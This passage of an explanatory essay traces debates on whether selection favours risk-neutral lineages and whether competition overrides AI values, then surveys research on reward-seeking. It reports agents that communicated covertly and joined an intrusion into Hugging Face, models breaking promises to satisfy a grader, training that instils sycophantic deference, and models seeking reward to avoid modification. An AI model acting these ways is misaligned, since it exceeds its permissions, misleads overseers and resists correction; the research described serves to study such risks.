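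In Sinn's model, a single growth factor of zero ends a lineage for good, but here the deposit would survive and the lineage would come back. It is less clear that this helps linear creatures in particular. A deposit that doesn't grow is a poor way to get large numbers. If the lineage's other resources doubled just 20 times in a billion years, a tenth of its wealth set aside at the start would end up as about a ten-millionth of the total. The deposit works mainly as insurance against extinction, which a risk-averse lineage has more reason to want than a risk-neutral one. Hanson replied that nobody had yet analysed worlds where choices do not multiply, and that the world so far had been "pretty multiplicative".

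Hanson then fell back on three more modest claims about Shulman's wars. He doubted that evolution would make creatures care about final outcomes, or make them risk-neutral about those outcomes. Both doubts hold up without the formula, and Sinn's theorem supports the second. His third claim, that even risk-neutral creatures would gamble on a war only if they thought it was the last, does not follow. If later risks are independent and multiply whatever a lineage has, they change the value of victory and the value of peace by the same average factor. A lineage that is risk-neutral about final outcomes should then be risk-neutral about the first war as well as the last. Hanson's claim can still be right if growth has a ceiling. A lineage that holds 1% of the universe and has a good chance of peacefully acquiring much more should value that 1% at more than a hundredth of the whole.

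Yudkowsky said that he did not know whether evolution would create creatures that care about final outcomes. He instead cited the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that AIs able to modify themselves would tend to become maximisers of expected utility. A creature with logarithmic preferences also maximises expected utility, so this argument doesn't settle the dispute. But Yudkowsky also thought it fairly likely that AIs whose goals nobody had specified exactly would value things by simply adding them up, which would make their preferences linear. He contrasted them with satisficers, minds that want only enough of something. Satisficers would be less dangerous to their rivals, since they would try to take over only if they knew they could win or feared a strong threat to what they already had.

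Hanson ended with some frustration that people kept asserting, as if someone had proved it, that evolution must select for creatures that maximise their expected number of descendants. He wrote that Sinn's paper was a precise counterexample. He was also right about a narrower claim, that the result still holds if luck is correlated within long blocks of time but independent between blocks.

### Whether a large lineage shares its luck

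Dai doubted that Sinn's model described many real risks, because in it all members of a population have the same luck, however many there are. He pointed out that members of a growing lineage can live in different places or make their living in different ways, so that no one misfortune strikes them all. He suggested a small change to the model, in which a population splits in two whenever it reaches a certain size, and each half then has its own luck. The separate groups then behave like individuals that take independent risks, and selection no longer favours caution.

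Dai could think of only one kind of risk during human evolution that spreading out would not have reduced: a catastrophe large enough to kill everyone, such as a supernova or an asteroid strike, against which caution would have been useless anyway. Another commenter proposed parasites, which spread more easily in a dense population and may explain why so many species reproduce sexually. Dai answered that a defence against parasites also raises the average number of descendants, so risk-neutral creatures would adopt it too.

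Hanson replied that one can divide any risk into a correlated and an uncorrelated part. Everyone agreed that creatures should be nearly risk-neutral about the uncorrelated part, so it made sense to study the correlated part on its own. This answers Dai in theory but leaves open how much correlated risk there is. Robson and Robalino's example of an ancient population crash that killed most but not all of our ancestors suggests that Dai's list was too short. Distance also does little to protect a lineage of identical copies that share a flaw. In Shulman's scenario, the war comes before any colonization probes have escaped, when a lineage has had little chance to spread out.

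Dai also complained that he could not think of a way to test Sinn's theory. *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation* (Hintze, Olson and colleagues, 2013) describes later simulations that do not test the theory but are relevant to his point about numbers. Each simulated agent took a single gamble in its lifetime. It inherited a probability of winning between zero and one, and the prize was one divided by that probability. For example, an agent with 0.5 had an even chance of two or nothing, and an agent with 1 was certain to get one. All these gambles have the same average payoff, so without selection for caution, the inherited probability should average 0.5 over many runs.

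In populations of 100, the preference for safety rose to 0.69 after 950 generations. In populations of 5,000 or more, agents showed little or no preference, and Hintze and colleagues concluded that caution evolves only in populations of fewer than about 1,000. But it also evolved in a population of 16,384 divided into 128 groups of 128, even when many agents moved between groups. The researchers linked this to estimates that early humans lived in groups of about 150. The preference evolved only when gambles were rare and had very high stakes, and it faded if agents also received a large fixed payoff or repeated the gamble many times in their lives.

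The biologist John Gillespie explained the effect of population size with a formula that reduces a strategy's average success by the variance of its results divided by the population's size. The even chance of two or nothing has a variance of one, so it lowers an agent's success by 1% in a population of 100 but by only 0.01% in a population of 10,000.

Each agent in these simulations faced independent risks, so the results show how quickly such risks average out as the number of agents grows. This supports Dai's view that large lineages can ignore independent risks, a view Hanson never denied. The simulations include no shared risks, so they are not evidence against Sinn's theorem. They also suggest that splitting into groups does not always make creatures bolder. In Dai's model, successful groups can grow and split again, whereas Hintze and colleagues kept every group the same size, so agents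 competed mainly with their neighbours.

### Strategies or utility functions

Dai then asked whether selection produces utility functions at all. If risks were shared in odd-numbered periods and independent in even-numbered ones, selection would favour creatures that have logarithmic preferences in odd periods and are risk-neutral in even ones. Dai thought it an abuse of the term to call this a utility function, since an investor has a single utility function for their income as a whole, and their attitude to each investment follows from it. Dai concluded that selection favours strategies rather than utility functions, and that this may be why humans don't seem to have direct preferences about how many descendants they have.

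Robson and Robalino's rule for mixed gambles covers both kinds of period. But it describes the growth of a whole lineage, and individual members need not have the preferences it implies. On economists' usual scale of aversion to shared risk, a risk-neutral agent scores zero and a logarithmic one scores one. Heller and Nehama found that a population grows at almost the best possible rate if its members' scores are spread evenly between zero and two. Hardly any member of such a population is exactly logarithmic. Hanson's prediction is therefore less informative about "what creatures want" than he had hoped, even where it is right about how their lineages behave.

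### Most worlds or most creatures

Dai's last objection concerned what it means for a lineage to win. He imagined a war between linear and logarithmic creatures who do not know how large a population their universe can support. They assign a 99.99% probability to a limit of 10^100 and a 0.01% probability to a limit of 10^200. Each side must choose between a strategy that wins in the smaller universe and one that wins in the larger. If both choose the same strategy, they reach a stalemate.

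The linear creatures prepare for the larger universe, because a 0.01% chance of 10^200 descendants gives an expected 10^196. The logarithmic creatures prepare for the smaller one, because they value the larger population only twice as much and it is far less likely. Each kind gets what it wants, since the logarithmic creatures almost certainly win and the linear creatures have a far larger expected population. More generally, logarithmic creatures come to dominate most possible worlds, while linear ones dominate the few with the largest populations.

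Dai raised this again in 2011, in the comments under Hanson's post *Dreamtime Finance*. The post was about the Kelly rule, under which investors divide their money among assets in proportion to the payouts they expect from each. Hanson argued that funds following something close to this rule, and reinvesting most of their gains, would eventually dominate financial markets unless the world coordinated to stop them. He did not expect this soon, since a century of large markets had been far too short. Dai noted that he and Hanson had never resolved their earlier debate, and asked why we should care more about dominating most possible worlds than about taking over the few "that are really worth taking over".

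Dai also had an argument aimed at Hanson, who had endorsed the self-indication assumption. Under this assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from all the creatures in all possible worlds, so worlds with more creatures count for more. Dai argued that we should therefore expect to be descended from creatures that maximised their expected number of descendants, since most possible creatures are.

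Hanson replied that his post was about prices, not numbers of descendants. Investors can gain or lose market share without changing how many people exist, and in that case the self-indication assumption gives no extra weight to the worlds where risk-neutral investors got lucky. He agreed that creatures who maximise their expected distant returns will have the highest expected returns, but he saw little reason to expect selection to produce them.

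Hanson's way of counting is the natural one for forecasting who will probably be in charge, and Sinn built it into his definition of selective dominance. But it does not determine which outcome a lineage should want. A lineage with linear preferences could understand all of this and still accept near-certain defeat for a tiny chance of an enormous population.

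## Whether competition would override the values AIs start with

In his December 2021 essay *On Evolved Values*, Hanson went beyond patience and risk to consider what evolved creatures would want for its own sake. He expected our descendants to value having more descendants and to know this about themselves directly and abstractly. He called this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knew.

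Hanson argued that selection shapes brains to act roughly as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted more descendants than their rivals, at least in the environments where they evolved. Humans do this through what he called "a big mess of opaque habits and desires", which works badly when the environment changes. A taste for sweet food helped people when ripe fruit was scarce, but it harms those who live near a supermarket. A creature that knows it wants descendants can work out what to do in places where none of its ancestors has been, so Hanson expected such creatures to do better in varied and changing environments.

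Hanson thought this applied to both biological and artificial descendants, and that institutions would not prevent it. If mobs punish anyone who breaks their norms, selection will favour creatures that please mobs as a means to having more descendants. If a democratic world government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour those who gain influence over it. Altruism would not prevent it either, because someone who has fewer descendants because they built a useful bridge helps civilization today but makes such people rarer in future.

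Hanson saw only one way to keep competition from overriding the values AIs start with, which was to stop evolution or slow it drastically. That would take a strong civilization-wide government, and would work only until we met expanding alien civilizations. He also feared that such a civilization would slowly rot, and did not think the attempt was worth it. In a later note, he acknowledged that there may be many possible equilibria, including some in which maximizing reproduction also serves other values, but he thought these might be hard to maintain.

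### What the prediction requires

Selection can shape AIs' behaviour without eliminating their initial values. One requirement for eliminating them is that competition lasts long enough. Suppose an AI lineage wants to fill the galaxy with cathedrals and spends 1% of its resources on them in every generation, while an otherwise identical rival spends everything on growth. The builders are about 90% as large as their rival after 10 generations, half as large after 69, and less than 1% as large after 500. If a treaty or a singleton ends the competition early, most of the builders' share survives.

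Selection can also only act on values that affect success. The cathedral lineage could put off all building until its rivals were gone. Until then it would behave exactly like a lineage that wants descendants, so selection could not distinguish them, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008. Hanson in effect answers this in his second step, where he expects a direct desire for descendants to work better. That seems right for creatures with muddled drives, but it is less convincing for an AI that can easily work out that it needs descendants in order to build cathedrals. If competition never ends, though, the lineage never builds anything, and its values survive without ever affecting the world.

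Finally, values have to vary, either because lineages start out with different ones or because copying changes them. One reader at Overcoming Bias imagined two groups of equal size. Group A rates descendants at 10 out of 10 but is bad at getting what it wants, while the more effective group B rates them at only 4. Once B makes up 95% of the population, the average rating falls from 7 to about 4.3. Hanson's prediction can still come true later if some members of B come to want descendants more without losing skill, but that never happens if B's members are exact copies.

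Engineers can copy software exactly, so a lineage of AIs could avoid accidental changes for a very long time. Training a successor on a predecessor's output is less reliable. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), researchers gave a language model an owl-related trait and passed it down through ten generations of models by training them on numbers. The trait appeared in 56% of responses in the first generation and 21% in the tenth, compared with none of 300 responses from the original model without the trait. It faded more slowly in the models' internal activity, as measured by a probe, than in their responses. Such drift weakens a trait without replacing it with a desire for descendants, but it could supply the variation that selection needs.

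### Freezing values

Yudkowsky expected AIs to end this variation themselves. On 11 December 2008, six days after *Evolved Desires*, he posted a list of his positions, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. He thought that, by default, researchers with shallow insight would build an AI that starts to improve itself haphazardly. Its changes would make it more capable on balance, but some might also alter its values. Eventually it would become intelligent enough to guarantee the results of its changes, "at which point its values freeze (forever)".

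The usual reason to expect AIs to keep their values is that an agent judges changes to itself by its present values. An AI that wants cathedrals will expect fewer of them if it comes to want something else instead, so it will avoid that change if it can. On this view, an AI will keep whatever values it has when it becomes able to prevent such changes, and these may not be the ones its makers intended.

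Yudkowsky wanted researchers to provide the guarantee from the beginning, using techniques that would hold through a billion successive self-modifications. He wanted the AI to work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, rather than be given its programmers' personal values. Hanson replied that this goal would still be its makers' preference, however abstract, and that many people would see an attempt to put such an AI in charge as an act of war.

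Freezing an AI's values stops them from changing, but AIs with other values can still outcompete it. Suppose a hundred lineages of similar size, all with different values, freeze those values on the same day. The lineages whose values hinder their growth least will grow fastest and come to outnumber the rest. If one of the hundred wants only descendants, Hanson's prediction can come true without any mind changing its values. Yudkowsky avoided this problem because he expected one AI to overtake everyone. He thought his argument would still work if that took two years, but Hanson objected that the world might then have a year to destroy the AI.

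The two therefore agree more than they seem to about which conditions would lead to which outcomes. A civilization-wide government that can stop evolution is a singleton, or close to one, and under a singleton the initial values can last.

They returned to the subject in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill us all. Hanson's review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), appeared the same day. He summarized the book's first premise as the claim that knowing how natural selection or training produced a mind tells us little about what it will want in other circumstances. Hanson expects values to change with or without AI, so he objects that an argument that treats any such change as the loss of all value would condemn much more than AI.

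The book's premise and Hanson's prediction in *On Evolved Values* could both be true, though they may seem to conflict. Hanson uses selection to predict much of what our descendants will want, but his prediction is about lineages that selection never stops shaping, while the book's premise is about a mind that has left the process that shaped it. The first AIs could want something unpredictable, and their distant descendants could still want to have descendants of their own.

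### Who does the selecting

Developers will compete for customers long before AIs compete with one another for territory. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that this is already enough for natural selection to act on AIs, because AI systems vary, new ones inherit much from old ones, and companies and armies adopt those that give them an advantage. He expected the winners to be AIs that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power. He called such AIs selfish in the sense that biologists call genes selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whatever they feel or intend.

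The philosophers Simon Friederich and Maarten Boudry replied that this looks more like domestication than evolution in the wild. Dog breeders also choose which animals reproduce, and they have mostly chosen docile ones. Companies that sell AI assistants have similar reasons to prefer obedience, so even fierce competition need not favour selfish AIs. A reader of Hanson's essay at Overcoming Bias made a related point by citing Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which communities of software minds design new members to have no interest in reproduction. Friederich and Boudry conceded that Hendrycks's conclusion would be much more plausible if AIs went feral and reproduced without human supervision.

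The success of domestication depends on the breeder's choices, however. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) modelled this in *Alignment by Socialization*, extending Brennan and Lo's earlier work on shared risk. In each generation, all copies of an AI agent face the same choice between finishing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. People then reward one of the two actions, and copies that chose the other leave no successors.

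Suppose people reward the task in 80% of generations and the rule in the other 20%. A lineage that always chooses the task dies out the first time people reward the rule, which takes five generations on average. The fastest-growing lineage sends 80% of its copies to the task and 20% to the rule. After 100 generations, a lineage that sends 90% to the task is about 1/85 the size of the fastest-growing one.

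In a test environment that rewards only finished tasks, the lineage that always chooses the task grows fastest. Brennan and colleagues point out that this is true whatever objectives its developers built in, because selection acts only on behaviour. They apply this to an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tasks in separate computing environments. The agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the tests rewarded only success at the task, an agent that adapted to them would learn to break rules that stood in its way. The incident does not establish that the agents acquired their behaviour this way, and some of them refused or held back.

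The model also covers agents that learn from experience how often people reward each action, and these agents can lose their good conduct. If an agent starts with no preference, sees people reward the rule 98 times in a row, and estimates the odds by the standard Bayesian method, it will choose the task 1% of the time. After another 98 rounds in which only the task earns a reward, it will choose the task half the time. But just 10 such rounds raise the figure from 1% to 10%, so violations become common well before the agent stops favoring the rule. Agents that forget old experience lose their good conduct even more easily.

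A built-in prohibition doesn't wear off, but it can't adapt if the designers got the rule wrong. If people sometimes reward the forbidden action, the first such occasion wipes out a lineage whose copies all refuse it. The model makes selection unusually harsh because every copy faces the same verdict and a wrong choice leaves no successors. In the 80% example, if only half of the verdicts apply to every copy, the best share for the task rises from 80% to 88%. People do all the rewarding in the model, so it doesn't cover the unsupervised reproduction that worried Friederich and Boudry.

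### Selection during training

Developers select among behaviours whenever they train a model with reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This differs from competition between lineages, because nothing competes for resources and the developers decide what to reward and when to stop. But researchers can watch this selection as it happens.

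Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, describes it exactly. Let T be the average level of some trait in a model's answers, s the amount of the trait in one answer, and ω the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. Then:

change in T = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × change in s]

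The first term, a covariance, is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. The second covers changes in how much of the trait a given answer has, and is zero for any trait that depends only on the answer's text. Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering, and a training step multiplies the probability of each of these by 1.1 and of the others by 0.9. The covariance is 0.05, so the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 55%. This can happen even if the grader doesn't reward flattery itself, as long as flattering answers score better for some other reason. If no answer is flattering to begin with, the covariance is zero, so selection cannot increase the share of flattering answers.

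To test this, the researchers trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. The equation closely matched the change. With four options, copying these suggestions is a good way to earn reward, so the side effect was not quite accidental. But the developers would have unintentionally trained a model to defer to whoever spoke last.

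A more worrying possibility is that a model learns to care about the grader. Such a model does whatever it believes will score well, while an obedient model does what its developers intend. They behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Using invented documents, they trained one copy of each version to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy to believe the reverse.

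They then gave the copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. Copies of a late version broke the promise 87% of the time if they believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% of the time if they believed it wanted honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the late version's behavior depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted. Across 14 coding evaluations in which the grader preferred a different programming style from users or developers, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though the strength of the trend varied.

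The early version broke its promise less often under both beliefs than it had before reading the documents, probably because the documents made honesty more salient in general. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either figure alone. The results may also be specific to o3. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

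Results might differ partly because some training is more varied. If a developer makes 1,000 training updates in one environment, a habit that works only there can gain from all of them. If 10 updates come from each of 100 environments, each local habit can gain from only 10, while a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards can still gain from all 1,000. In a toy model described in *Physics of RL*, sufficiently diverse training lets reward-seeking dominate even if it was very improbable at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a general mathematical framework for such pressures and tests it on several kinds of training. The framework similarly predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as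 seeking reward.

This is the closest parallel in training to initial values disappearing under competition, but it is not inevitable. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several related motivations that training could favour about equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers can also change which motivations score well. In a technique called inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so a model that takes it is still following instructions. An obedient model can then score almost as well as one that cares only about reward.

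Reward-seeking behaviour also does not prove that the initial values are gone. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that seek reward for its own sake from models that seek it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification. Their method cannot separate the two, because both do what the grader rewards while they are being graded. A model of the second kind could keep its original values through training, and would have no reason to keep satisfying graders that could no longer affect its goals.
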